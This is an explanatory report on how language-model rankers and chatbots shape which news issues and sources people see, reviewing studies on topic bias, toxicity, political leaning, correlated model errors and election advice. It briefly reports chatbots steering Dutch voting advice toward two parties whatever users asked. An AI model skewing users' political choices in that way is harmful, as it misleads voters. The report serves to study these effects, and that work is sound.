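Ranking by predicted engagement requires waiting for reactions, but these arrive quickly on a large platform, and LinkedIn retrains its ranker every day. Speed matters because spikes of attention usually last only hours or days, as Di Marco and colleagues note.

A language model can rank a post before anyone has reacted to it, but it takes a long time to read posts. LinkedIn has a few hundred milliseconds to rank a feed, while a system built on GPT-5 in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) took several minutes to rate posts. An operator could rate posts continuously before users open the app, but this would cost more.

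The model may also misjudge news about events after its training. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that GPT-4o, by now an old model, checked claims from before 2024 with 70% accuracy and claims from after the start of 2025 with 49%. Web search can supply the missing facts. Without it, a model might not move up a post about a new virus because it doesn't recognize the name.

Models can also put too much weight on dates. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and Chen (2025) added invented publication dates to passages and asked seven models to rank them by relevance. All seven promoted passages with newer dates, in one case by 95 places. The effect was weaker in larger models. If news rankers behave the same way, they could place a slow problem such as decaying water pipes below that morning's events.

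### Changing the ranking

An operator can instruct a language model to "Give more space to schools". With an engagement ranker, the operator can change the weights or retrain the model, but neither directly sets how much coverage of crime or schools users see.

Changing one line of a language model's instructions can substantially change which posts it selects. Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) tested six short instructions in *Polarization by Default*, using posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Models favored toxic posts or did not avoid them when asked for engaging posts, but avoided them when asked for informative ones. Other preferences barely changed with the wording, so an operator has to test an instruction before relying on it.

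A user's request has less effect when it determines only part of a post's score. *Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a system that adds together how well each post matches the request and how much engagement the platform predicts for it, with one number setting the balance between them. If engagement gets more weight, a user who asks for fewer posts about crime may still see many of them.

### Measuring the difference with exposure share

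Researchers can compare the two methods by each issue's exposure share, which they can calculate for a feed of any length:

exposure share = sum of the position weights of the issue's posts ÷ sum of the position weights of all posts

The position weight is the amount of attention that a place in the feed gets. In the following invented example, a feed has four posts, with position weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 from top to bottom. The engagement ranker scores each post by adding the chance of a like to ten times the chance of a reply. A language model ranks the same posts under two separate instructions. One is to put the posts of most public importance first, and the other is to put the posts about the most immediate danger to residents first.

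| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement score | Share by engagement | Share by importance | Share by danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.04 | 0.020 | 0.24 | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Football | 0.08 | 0.010 | 0.18 | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Prices | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.13 | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Water pollution | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 10% | 30% | 40% |

With the same posts, switching from ranking by predicted engagement to ranking by public importance lowers the shares of crime and football by 20 percentage points each and raises those of prices and water pollution by 20 points each. Changing the instruction from public importance to immediate danger then lowers the share of prices by 20 points and raises those of crime and water pollution by 10 points each.

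The company could also change its engagement weights. If a reply counted the same as a like, football would come first with 0.09, followed by crime with 0.06. But as long as likes and replies both count in a post's favor, no choice of weights can move water pollution out of last place, because it has the lowest chance of both. Prices can't overtake football either, because football has a higher chance of both. To change these results, the company would have to count something else, such as reading time, or add a special rule, whereas with a language model it would only have to change the instruction.

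The results depend on the position weights. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), where language models imitated human users, 70% of all actions went to the first three posts, and fewer than 1% of posts below tenth place got any response. Chan and colleagues found a more gradual decline by position among real people choosing Reddit posts.

Variety in other respects can make a narrow range of issues harder to notice. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) distinguishes diversity in popularity from diversity of topics. For example, a feed could include dozens of little-known writers who all write about crime.

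A 20-point gain in exposure share could have a much smaller effect on the public agenda, especially in a short list, since reordering headlines made little difference in Bryanov's experiment.

### When a few models rank many feeds

A misjudgment by a model that ranks feeds for many apps affects the users of all of them, not just one app's users. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organization that uses it and still leave society worse off, because the organizations all make the same mistakes.

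Suppose five apps with equally large audiences each use a different ranker. Each ranker gives crime somewhat too much or too little exposure, compared with some standard, such as what a panel of residents would choose. If *n* rankers' errors each have variance *s*² and every pair has correlation *r*, their average error has variance

*s*² × (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Adding more rankers shrinks the second part, because independent errors partly cancel out, but doesn't change the first.

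| Correlation between the five rankers | Variance of the average error | Typical error, if each ranker is typically off by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0 | 0.2*s*² | 4.5 points |
| *r* = 0.8 | 0.84*s*² | 9.2 points |

With a correlation of 0.8, five rankers are hardly better than one, and even a thousand would typically be off by 8.9 points. The formula also assumes that errors average zero. If every model gives crime five points too much, the average will be five points too high, whatever the correlation.

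A few models behind many feeds could therefore shift a whole country's agenda in one direction, even if competing companies own the apps. This is an inference from the formula, and the likelihood of such a shift depends on how closely the models' choices match.

### How similar are models' choices?

The closest evidence comes from a study of how models rank sentences within a document. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) took 120 web documents that people had highlighted for their own purposes and asked 18 models from 11 developers to rank the sentences by importance. They then compared selections of equal size, 14 of the 70 sentences in a typical document. Two readers had 4.1 sentences in common, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 had 8.7.

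Much of this overlap arises because people and models both favor sentences in certain positions. After allowing for position and length, two readers shared 0.6 more sentences than expected by chance, and the two models shared 2.8 more. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 agreed unusually closely, but by the same measure the median pair of models still agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers did.

The comparison favors the models because the researchers took each model's top choices, but had to pick at random from the highlights of readers who had marked too many sentences. Treating the models the same way halved the gap separating GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 from the readers. Unlike the readers, the models were also following an instruction.

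Different instructions may reduce the agreement. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe reworded the request but kept its goal, a model kept 91% of its usual agreement with itself. When they changed the goal to predicting what a reader would highlight, the figure fell to 39%, though part of the drop may be because the model was worse at the new task. If five apps all prompt a model for "the most important news", their feeds may therefore be similar even if the wording differs. Feeds from apps with different goals would probably differ more.

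In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. The 0.77 may exaggerate how alike the models are, because Spiro calculated the errors by subtracting the same outcome from each model's forecast of an event. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

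In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65, and more accurate models had more similar errors. The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants at random. If 20 apps ranked news with language models, a story could likewise miss the top of all 20 feeds.

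Some applicants may deserve rejection from every firm, though, and some stories may deserve to be left out of every feed. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) make a related objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Models may give the same answers because some questions are easy and others hard. When the researchers adjusted for difficulty on two sets of test questions, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But they also found that this adjustment can hide real similarity if all the models compared are alike. If five rankers all lead with a flood, they may share a bias or the flood may be the day's biggest story. Telling which is true requires a standard of importance that doesn't come from the models.

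None of these studies measured how strongly models' errors correlate when they rank issues in a feed. A correlation of 0.8 is an assumption, though Spiro's result makes it plausible.

### Does personalization cancel the tilt?

A language model's tendency to rank one issue higher might have little effect on the public as a whole, because people don't all see the same feed, especially if they choose or design their own. *Predicting Custom-Feed Returns for New Bluesky Posts* (2026) tracked 5,000 custom feeds on Bluesky in a single week.

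Personalization alone doesn't cancel a tilt toward an issue that all feeds share. Suppose crime takes up 10% of one resident's feed and 30% of another's, for an average of 20%. If a new model adds 5 points to both, the feeds still differ by 20 points, but the average rises to 25%. To keep the average at 20%, the model would have to add crime to some feeds and remove as much from others.

User choice works better if people's requests override the model's own tendencies. The model can promote crime stories much more easily when a resident asks for "what matters in my city" than when they ask for "only school news." If most people make vague requests or never change the default, thousands of feeds could still lean toward the same issues. The strength of this objection depends largely on how often people on a large platform do either.

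Engagement ranking has a similar problem, because one company's weights affect everyone who uses its feed. Competing engagement rankers could also independently favor posts about crime if people everywhere argue about it. None of the studies described here compared how often each method leads different platforms to make the same errors, so the evidence doesn't show that language models are worse.

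### Feedback loops

A language model with a fixed instruction doesn't learn from clicks, so it avoids the most direct form of the feedback loop in which popular posts become more visible, which gains them more reactions. The loop returns if the operator shows the model each post's like count, retrains it on user behavior, or gives it a history of what the user has read.

Park, Lee and Lee (2026) simulated such loops in *EchoTrace*, using records of people's choices of films, books and local businesses. In each of five rounds, the systems recommended items, the simulated users accepted all of them, and the researchers retrained the systems on the results. The recommendations increasingly concentrated on popular items.

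One system used a language model to recommend films based partly on each user's history. When users accepted every recommendation, the item in their history that the model gave the most attention was, for 86% to 92% of users, one the system had recommended earlier. When half of the new items came from people's real choices instead, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. The system's accuracy at predicting people's real choices also rose over the five rounds, whereas it had fallen when users accepted everything.

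The conditions were artificial and the system used a small, old language model, but a news app could have the same problem. If it shows a resident mostly crime stories and then tells the model that she has been reading about crime, the model may predict that she wants more. Recording which stories she chose herself, for example by searching for them, would give the model better evidence of her interests.

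A slower loop, so far only conjectured, could form if writers cover the issues that a popular model favors and developers then train new models on that coverage.

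## Which posts and topics do language models pick when asked to rank?

A language model told only to "Rank these posts" mostly picks posts about public affairs and leaves out most posts about daily life. Pagan and colleagues found this in *Polarization by Default* (April 2026), using 5,000 posts from each of X, Bluesky and Reddit. In each trial, they drew 100 posts at random from one platform and asked GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.0 Flash for the top ten.

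The researchers tested three models on posts from three platforms with six instructions, running each of the 54 combinations 100 times. In total, the models read 540,000 posts, counting repeats, and picked 54,000. They saw at most the first 200 characters of each post, without like counts, author names or information about a reader.

### More news, less daily life

The researchers used a classifier to label each post by topic. The table shows the results for X, averaged over the three models. Each share in the table is the topic's share of the pool plus the change that Pagan and colleagues report.

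| Instruction | News and social concern | Diaries and daily life | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All posts in the pool* | *41%* | *29%* | *14%* |
| Neutral ("Rank these posts") | 77% | 6% | 9% |
| Controversial (posts that provoke thought or debate) | 83% | 6% | 5% |
| Engaging (most likes, shares and comments) | 69% | 13% | 9% |
| Informative (most educational) | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| General (most interesting to a general audience) | 37% | 20% | 15% |
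| Popular (most likely to go viral) | 32% | 30% | 14% |

The neutral instruction nearly doubled the share of news posts and cut the share about daily life by about four fifths. It still gave the models some guidance, because all six instructions ended by asking for posts "from most to least relevant". The researchers didn't specify what the posts should be relevant to, and all three models tended to rank public affairs as more relevant than daily life.

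News made up 76% of the pool on Bluesky and 82% on Reddit, and the neutral instruction raised those shares to 92% and 97%. Pagan and colleagues write that the popular instruction reduced news on all three platforms, but their figures show a reduction only on X, and even there the three models differed widely.

The preference for news also appeared in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality*, the follow-up that Pagan and colleagues published in November 2026. The study used 10,000 posts by 1,000 survey respondents and a newer version of Gemini. Under the neutral instruction, news made up about 60% of the posts the models picked and about 32% of those they passed over, a difference of 27.6 percentage points. The odds of selection were about 2.4 to 2.8 times as high for news posts as for other posts after the researchers controlled for length, tone and other features. Topic remained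 the strongest predictor of selection when the models could see likes and follower counts.

A resident would therefore be more likely to hear about the fire station if a language model ranked posts with a neutral instruction, and might be less likely to if the model were told to find viral posts. But the neutral instruction would not necessarily bring back the news outlets that X's engagement ranker displaced, because activists' posts about the border also count as news and social concern here.

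These results don't show which issues would gain. The news category includes the burglary, the school budget and the fire station. If all three gain equally, residents see more public affairs, but the order of issues stays the same. The "daily life" category may also include posts about public issues. A nurse's post about a terrible night shift could easily be classified there, although readers might learn more about the local hospital from it than from a news story.

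### How strong are these preferences?

Pagan and colleagues summarize each preference as *R*², the share of the variation in one thing that another accounts for. In April, the average *R*² was 0.055 for how polarizing a post was, 0.023 for its topic, 0.017 for its toxicity and 0.013 for its author's political leaning. These small figures are averages over all six instructions, and a low *R*² can go with a large change in what people see.

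About 41 out of 100 posts on X are about news, and under the neutral instruction the model takes 7.7 of its ten picks from them. A news post therefore has a 19% chance of being picked, almost five times the 4% chance for any other post. Yet on a rough calculation, whether a post is about news would account for only about 6% of the variation in which posts the model picks, because it also passes over four out of five news posts. Topic is therefore a very good guide to what the feed will mostly be about, but a poor guide to whether a particular post will appear.

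The ranking of the preferences is less certain than it looks. In April, the researchers calculated *R*² for polarization with a formula that assumes two groups of equal size, but the models picked only a tenth of the posts. The formula in their November study allows for unequal groups and would lower the value from 0.055 to about 0.02, roughly level with topic. But when they separately trained a program to predict the models' picks, polarization again ranked above topic.

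### Polarizing, or just political?

Pagan and colleagues scored each post from 0 to 1 for how polarizing it was. The posts the models picked scored higher than the pool by 0.231 under the controversial instruction, 0.208 under the neutral one, 0.157 under engaging and 0.149 under informative. The increase averaged about 0.02 under the general and popular instructions. The researchers conclude that a model's default behavior is an editorial choice, and that an operator can't avoid bias by leaving the instruction blank.

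That conclusion holds for topics, but the evidence on polarization is weaker. The same classifier produced both the polarization scores and the topic labels, and the two match suspiciously well.

| Platform | Average polarization score | Share of posts about news and social concern |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.45 | 45% |
| Bluesky | 0.80 | 78% |
| Reddit | 0.82 | 82% |

The polarization score may largely measure whether a post is about public affairs. If so, a calm explanation of the school budget would count as polarizing, and the finding that models amplify polarization would partly repeat the finding that they favor news. The November study's list of text measures no longer includes polarization. Researchers would have to compare angry and calm posts about the same issue to settle the question.

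The results on toxicity don't have this problem, because the researchers measured it with a different program. Toxicity scores also run from 0 to 1, and the pools averaged between 0.08 and 0.19.

| Model | Change in toxicity, engaging instruction | Change in toxicity, informative instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.138 | −0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.120 | −0.101 |
| GPT-4o Mini | +0.028 | −0.055 |

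Asking the models to pick engaging posts gave them much the same goal as an engagement ranker. Claude and Gemini evidently associate engaging posts with rudeness, and under this instruction they also picked posts with a more negative tone. An operator who replaces an engagement ranker with a language model but keeps the old goal may therefore still end up promoting rude and negative posts. The effect depends on the model, since GPT-4o Mini's picks changed much less.

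*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* reports that several of twelve models kept favoring certain sources even when researchers told them not to.

### Whose posts?

The April study found that models favored left-leaning authors on X. Left-leaning authors' share of the picks was 9 percentage points higher than their share of the pool, while right-leaning authors' share was 4.2 points lower. The gain for left-leaning authors was 16.7 points under the controversial instruction and 14.4 under the neutral one, but it disappeared under the popular one.

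This result was based on only 279 authors. The researchers used two small language models to infer the authors' leanings from their profiles and posts. For more than a third of the pool, the models disagreed or could not identify a leaning. In November, Pagan and colleagues instead used what 1,000 authors had reported about themselves, and found a different pattern.

| Author's ideology (self-reported) | Share among picked posts minus share among passed-over posts |
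|---|---|
| Left | +3.8 points |
| Center | −4.9 points |
| Center-right | −2.4 points |
| Right | +2.6 points |

Moderates now lost the most. When the researchers controlled for the posts' topics and writing style, left-leaning authors' advantage shrank but remained significant for all three models, while right-leaning authors' advantage did not. So right-leaning authors seem to have gained mainly by writing the kinds of posts that models pick, which explains only part of left-leaning authors' gain.

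When models also saw likes, author details and the authors' survey answers, the gap widened, with the left's advantage rising to 8.2 points and the right's falling to 1.0. Most of the change came from likes and account data, since revealing who the authors were made little further difference.

Age also mattered. People aged 65 and over gained 3.5 points and those aged 25 to 34 lost 2.7. One likely reason is that older people post more about public affairs. The topic made up 49% of posts by people over 65 and 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24, though the youngest group had only about 16 people. A model that ranks news highly can therefore favor the news that older people care about. If older people write about pensions and younger people write about rents, pensions could gain exposure even if no one instructed the model to promote them.

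### Re-ranking YouTube for individual viewers

Pagan and colleagues deliberately left out personalization, though real feeds adapt to each user. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a language model ranks for a particular person. The study used the YouTube histories of American adults from 2021 and 2022. In earlier research, automated accounts had replayed these histories video by video and recorded the 30 videos YouTube suggested after each one.

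The researchers gave a model short summaries of the last ten videos a person had watched and of the 30 suggestions, and asked it to reorder the suggestions. They kept only the 9,848 cases, from 97 people, in which at least half the history was about politics or society. The main results cover the 5,965 cases in which the history leaned right, because there were too few left-leaning histories for reliable estimates.

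One instruction was to rank videos by how well they fit the person's recent viewing, and it did not mention politics. A second version added that the ranking should "incorporate ideologically diverse viewpoints" where possible, and should not promote videos that were conspiratorial, extremist or known for misinformation.

The table shows how likely a video of each kind was to rank above one not of that kind. A random order would give 0.50. Cells with three figures list the results for GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, in that order. The last two models are from 2026.

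| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Plain instruction | With added constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a topic that dominated the person's history | 0.51 | 0.57, 0.60, 0.61 | 0.54, 0.55, 0.55 |
| Shares the history's political leaning | 0.50 | 0.59, 0.64, 0.71 | 0.46, 0.41, 0.46 |
| Conspiratorial or extremist | 0.48 | 0.61, 0.50, 0.62 | 0.43, 0.24, 0.29 |

With the plain instruction, all three models moved up videos on familiar topics and from the viewer's own political side. GPT-4o Mini and Qwen3.8 also promoted conspiratorial and extremist videos. With higher positions given more weight, such videos made up 20% of YouTube's top five suggestions and 35% of the top five under each of these two models.

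These effects probably come from matching people's histories rather than from language models themselves. Ghasemian and colleagues also ranked the videos with a simpler method that compares lists of numbers, much as X does when it searches for candidate posts. This method promoted conspiratorial and extremist videos even more, with a figure of 0.68. However, it can't be given a written instruction to stop promoting them, as a language model can.

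GPT-5.6 Sol did not significantly promote these videos even under the plain instruction. OpenAI may have built in restrictions that prevent this, since Sol refused 590 of 600 requests in another test that told it to match a viewer's politics. The researchers could not observe such restrictions directly. Qwen3.8 is also recent but promoted the videos more than the much older GPT-4o Mini did, so newer models do not always avoid promoting them.

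### What did the constraints cost?

Ghasemian and colleagues also tested a prompt that added a request for diverse viewpoints and a ban on extreme content to the plain instruction. These additions moved conspiratorial and extremist videos below where YouTube ranked them, cutting their weighted share of the top five to between 10% and 15%. They also reversed the advantage of videos from the viewer's own side. The top ten became more politically varied than under the plain instruction, but not detectably more varied than YouTube's. Because the request and the ban were tested together, we can't tell from the results how much each contributed.

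To measure how the constraints affected relevance, the researchers identified the suggestion whose content was closest to the next video the person watched. The chance that this suggestion would rank above another one was 0.50 in YouTube's order, between 0.58 and 0.64 under the plain instruction, and between 0.51 and 0.55 with the constraints. The constraints removed most of the language model's gain in relevance but left its ranking no worse than YouTube's. Ghasemian and colleagues present this tradeoff as acceptable.

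The comparison favors the language model because YouTube does not rank videos by similarity of content. In 106 cases, the video that the person watched next was among the 30 suggestions, so the researchers could check where each method had ranked it. YouTube scored 0.70, the plain instruction 0.72, and the instruction with constraints 0.59. These cases come from just 18 people, and they favor YouTube because they include only videos that it was still suggesting when the automated accounts replayed the histories. Still, they suggest that the constraints may worsen the ranking more than the main results imply.

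The benefit is uncertain too, because the labels for conspiratorial and extremist videos came from GPT-4o Mini. When the researchers checked its labels against human ones for 300 videos, 38% of the videos it had flagged were neither. The two human annotators also agreed only moderately before a third settled their disputes. The constraints may therefore have pushed down some videos that were merely heated, as an accurate video by a campaigner against the closure of the fire station might be.

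### The same issue, or the same side?

In real viewing histories, issue and political side usually go together, because someone who watches conservative videos about immigration tends to get suggestions for more of the same. Ghasemian and colleagues separated the two by building artificial histories. For example, a history might contain only strongly conservative videos about immigration, and the model then had to choose between liberal videos about immigration and conservative videos about abortion or elections.

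For immigration and abortion, all three models gave more weight to a video's issue than to its political side. A video on the same issue from the opposite side had a 71% to 100% chance of ranking above one on a different issue from the same side. For elections, the chance was 33% to 63%, and in most cases the models favored the viewer's side. The researchers think this is because election videos also discuss immigration, abortion and the economy, which makes the topic harder to match. When all the videos being ranked were about the same issue, the models favored the viewer's side for all three issues.

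This matters for the public agenda because a person can see both sides of an issue and still see too much of it. Someone who watches a few videos about immigration may get more of them from both left and right, which makes immigration more prominent in their feed even as the range of opinion widens. The constraints specified a range of viewpoints but not of issues, and videos on familiar topics kept a small advantage under them. An operator who wants to keep one issue from taking over a feed would have to ask for that separately.

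The researchers also sorted the videos into 16 topics, including crime, education, healthcare and immigration. They used the labels to check whether the suggestions matched each person's history, not to find which topics each model promoted across all viewers. The same labels could show whether a model suggests crime videos over education videos when a person's history doesn't explain the difference.

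### Asking models which issues matter

Researchers can also ask a model directly, but what they learn depends on the wording. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) asked models to rank the ten issues that mattered most to voters. That tests whether a model knows the public's priorities. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) asked how important various issues were in the United States, on a scale like those in opinion surveys, which comes closer to testing the model's own priorities. A model told to rank "important" posts first might draw on what it knows of the public's priorities or on its own.

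*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) asked ChatGPT for the three biggest problems in the world. ChatGPT put climate change and environmental degradation first and inequality third. The order was the same with a Democratic persona. With a Republican persona, inequality came first and environmental degradation third. People in Gallup's 2025 world survey most often named the economy, but Gallup asked about their own countries, and the 2009 wording experiment showed how much that difference affects answers.

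A model's stated priorities may also differ from its picks. For example, a model that names climate change as the most important issue may have to rank forty local posts that don't mention it, and so choose between a post about a burglary and one about the school budget. None of these studies asked a model for its priorities and then checked whether its rankings matched them.

Some of these priorities come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) compared the topics in models' answers before and after that training. Afterwards, the models mentioned renewable energy more often, and nuclear energy and alternative economic systems less often. If models show the same tendencies when ranking, a developer's training could change which solutions to a problem people read about, even across apps whose operators wrote different instructions.

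Models also give some arguments more weight than others within a single issue, which is framing rather than agenda-setting. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) tested eight models, several of them from 2026, with questions on 28 contested topics. All eight gave more emphasis to socially libertarian and economically left-wing arguments, even in answers that covered both sides.

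## Which issues and sources do chatbots bring up?

In the ranking tests, researchers gave each model a fixed set of posts. A chatbot that answers questions about the news has to find its own material, and it writes an answer instead of returning a list. The user also has more control than someone scrolling a feed, because they can ask about a particular issue or leave the choice to the chatbot.

### From a question to an answer

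Suppose a resident asks a chatbot, "What's going on in my city this week?" If the system searches the web, the model first turns the question into search terms. "City news this week" and "city council decisions" will bring back different pages. The model then writes its answer from a few of the pages it finds.

An issue can gain or lose prominence at each step, as in this invented example.

| | Crime | School budget | Fire station | Everything else |
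|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 local stories published that week | 30% | 10% | 2% | 58% |
| 10 stories that the search returns | 50% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 stories that the model uses | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 200 words of the answer | 40% | 35% | 0% | 25% |

The search raised crime's share from 30% to 50%, but the model lowered it to 40% by writing more about the budget. One of the ten stories in the search results was about the fire station, but the model didn't use it.

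If the resident instead asks why the council is closing the fire station, she has already heard of the closure, perhaps from a newspaper, so the chatbot has not put the issue on her agenda.

Some systems return a list for certain questions. Google turns off its AI Overviews for some breaking news searches and shows a row of publishers' headlines instead, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

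### Norway's 2025 election

During the 2025 Norwegian election campaign, Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared how much emphasis chatbots' answers, search engines and news websites gave to different issues, candidates and parties. For conventional questions, the emphasis on issues and candidates was very similar across all three. One would expect this if the chatbots searched the web and found mostly news coverage.

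The main difference was that news media concentrated on the large parties, while chatbots gave all the major parties roughly similar attention. Similar attention helps smaller parties become known, but whether it is fairer is debatable. A voter who wants to know who might lead the next government may be better served by coverage that reflects the parties' size.

When the question included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the answers changed significantly, and the chatbots emphasized issues and parties specific to that question. A nurse who mentions her job might read mainly about hospital staffing and the parties that talk about it most. She probably wants that, since she chose to mention her job, but she may mistake the answer for a summary of the whole campaign. If voters trust one party more on hospitals, the answer may also help that party without recommending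 it.

Geiß warns that users and chatbots could together create a starting point for "self-reinforcing spirals of partisan selectivity". For example, a user who tells a chatbot they are conservative might get conservative issues, ask more about those, and hear less about anything else. A small survey of voters that accompanied his study suggested that chatbots had little impact at the time, because few people used them and those who did mostly asked conventional questions.

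Chatbots can treat parties much less evenly when people ask for voting advice. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with two established online voting tools. It found that either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came out on top in more than 56% of cases, and in over 80% with one chatbot, whatever the user had asked (*AP warns*, 2025). The Norwegian and Dutch results are compatible because a chatbot can describe every party at similar length and still keep recommending the same two.

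The University of Amsterdam (2025) reported that 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and older. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were also recommending candidates to American voters before the November 2026 midterms.

### Same topic, fewer outlets

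When a user chooses the issue, a chatbot still selects whose reporting to use. Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, compared the selections of three models with those of Google News. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest English-language articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war, US tariffs and sea-level rise. This gave them 504 answers to compare with 168 Google News result pages.

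| | Links returned | Different outlets in total | Different outlets per topic, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

Gemini returned only about five links per answer, which helps explain its low total, and its average per topic was not significantly below Google's. The comparison is clearest for GPT-4o Mini, which returned almost as many links as Google News but from fewer than half as many outlets. It also spread its links among outlets significantly less evenly than Google News did.

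All three models also gave the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* less prominence than Google News did. Claude favored official and campaigning organizations, such as the White House, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch. Minici and colleagues think this was an attempt to rely less on journalists as intermediaries. It would let a government or campaign group put its own priorities in front of users without an editor deciding whether they deserve the space.

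The researchers measured leaning and accuracy using ratings of whole outlets from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They also checked reliability against a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain.

| Compared with Google News | Political leaning | Accuracy (Media Bias/Fact Check) | Reliability (Wikipedia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | Further right | Higher | Higher |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Further right | Slightly lower | Higher |
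| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Slightly further left | No significant difference | Higher |

"Further right" means further right than Google News, which earlier audits found to lean left, so the outlets that GPT-4o Mini and Claude chose were not necessarily right of center. How accurate Claude appears depends on whose ratings one accepts, and neither set shows whether the particular articles were accurate.

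Commercial deals may also affect which outlets chatbots link to. Minici and colleagues found that GPT-4o Mini, an OpenAI model, ranked 68 outlets with publicly documented OpenAI partnerships higher than the other systems did and gave them a larger share of its links. A partnership might make an outlet's articles easier for the model to find, or OpenAI might have made deals with outlets that its search already favored. A deal doesn't guarantee prominence, since the *Guardian* wasn't prominent in the test even though its owner had announced one three months earlier.

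Gemini's mix of sources was the closest to Google News's, perhaps because both are Google products. If so, a chatbot's search system may shape its answers as much as its language model does, and an operator who changed only the written instruction would leave part of the problem unsolved.

All three models are now old, and current ones may choose differently. The researchers also supplied the topics, so the test shows little about which issues chatbots bring up. To learn that, they would have had to ask something like "What's in the news today?" and count the issues in the answers, as Geiß did for an election.

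### How many people ask, and what for

The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026*, based on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, found that 10% of people used a chatbot for news in a typical week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called AI their main source of news. According to Press Gazette, the growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Southern and Eastern Europe, while use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

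People who use chatbots for news tend to follow the news closely already. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who got news once a day. The most common use was asking a follow-up question (42% of users), which usually means the issue came from somewhere else. Getting the latest news, the request that leaves the choice of issues most open, was a use for 35%. That is roughly three or four in every hundred people, since 10% use chatbots for news.

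For the few people who get news from chatbots, the answer itself may largely determine what they see. Across 27 markets, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through to the original source. That is a little under half of the chatbot users, and people may overstate how often they click.

Use of chatbots for election information was also limited. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 American adults in mid-October 2026, 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the midterms, according to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026).

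The AI summaries above search results may reach more people than chatbots do. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* reports a London School of Economics study in which 20.3% of Britons used chatbots to look for political information and 24.6% got some from Google's AI Overviews. People who use a search engine can receive a model's selection of issues without choosing to consult a chatbot.

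### One agenda or many?

Chatbots may mostly pass on the news media's agenda. The Norwegian results support this for conventional questions. The popularity of follow-up questions also supports it, because people have to hear about an issue before they can ask more about it. Chatbots can also give nearly the same links each time they get the same request. When Minici and colleagues put the same requests to GPT-4o Mini ten times, two answers to a request typically had a similarity of 0.8 (the number of links they shared divided by the number of distinct links across both). For two lists of ten links, that is about nine in common. People who ask the same question may therefore see a more uniform selection than people who each browse a few news sites.

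Alternatively, chatbots may split the public agenda into personal ones, as the Norwegian answers to questions with personal details suggest. Minici and colleagues repeated their test with 16 descriptions of the user, combining wealth, sex, age and political ideology, and found no significant change in the variety, leaning or accuracy of the outlets. But every request fixed the topic, so the descriptions could not change which issue the answer was about. A chatbot could still tell a nurse about hospitals and a farmer about subsidies while taking both stories from the same broadcaster.

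How much this splits the public depends on how many people give such details. Suppose everyone who asks a conventional question gets the same set of issues, and everyone who adds personal details gets a different set. If one user in ten adds details, the chance that two randomly chosen users both get the common set is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If half do, the chance falls to 25%.

The Norwegian survey suggests that few users currently add such details, so chatbots probably pass on more of the shared agenda than they break up. That could change even if users keep the same habits, because some chatbots remember earlier conversations. A nurse who mentioned her job in March might get an answer about hospitals in September without mentioning it again. Minici and colleagues deliberately tested the models without that history.

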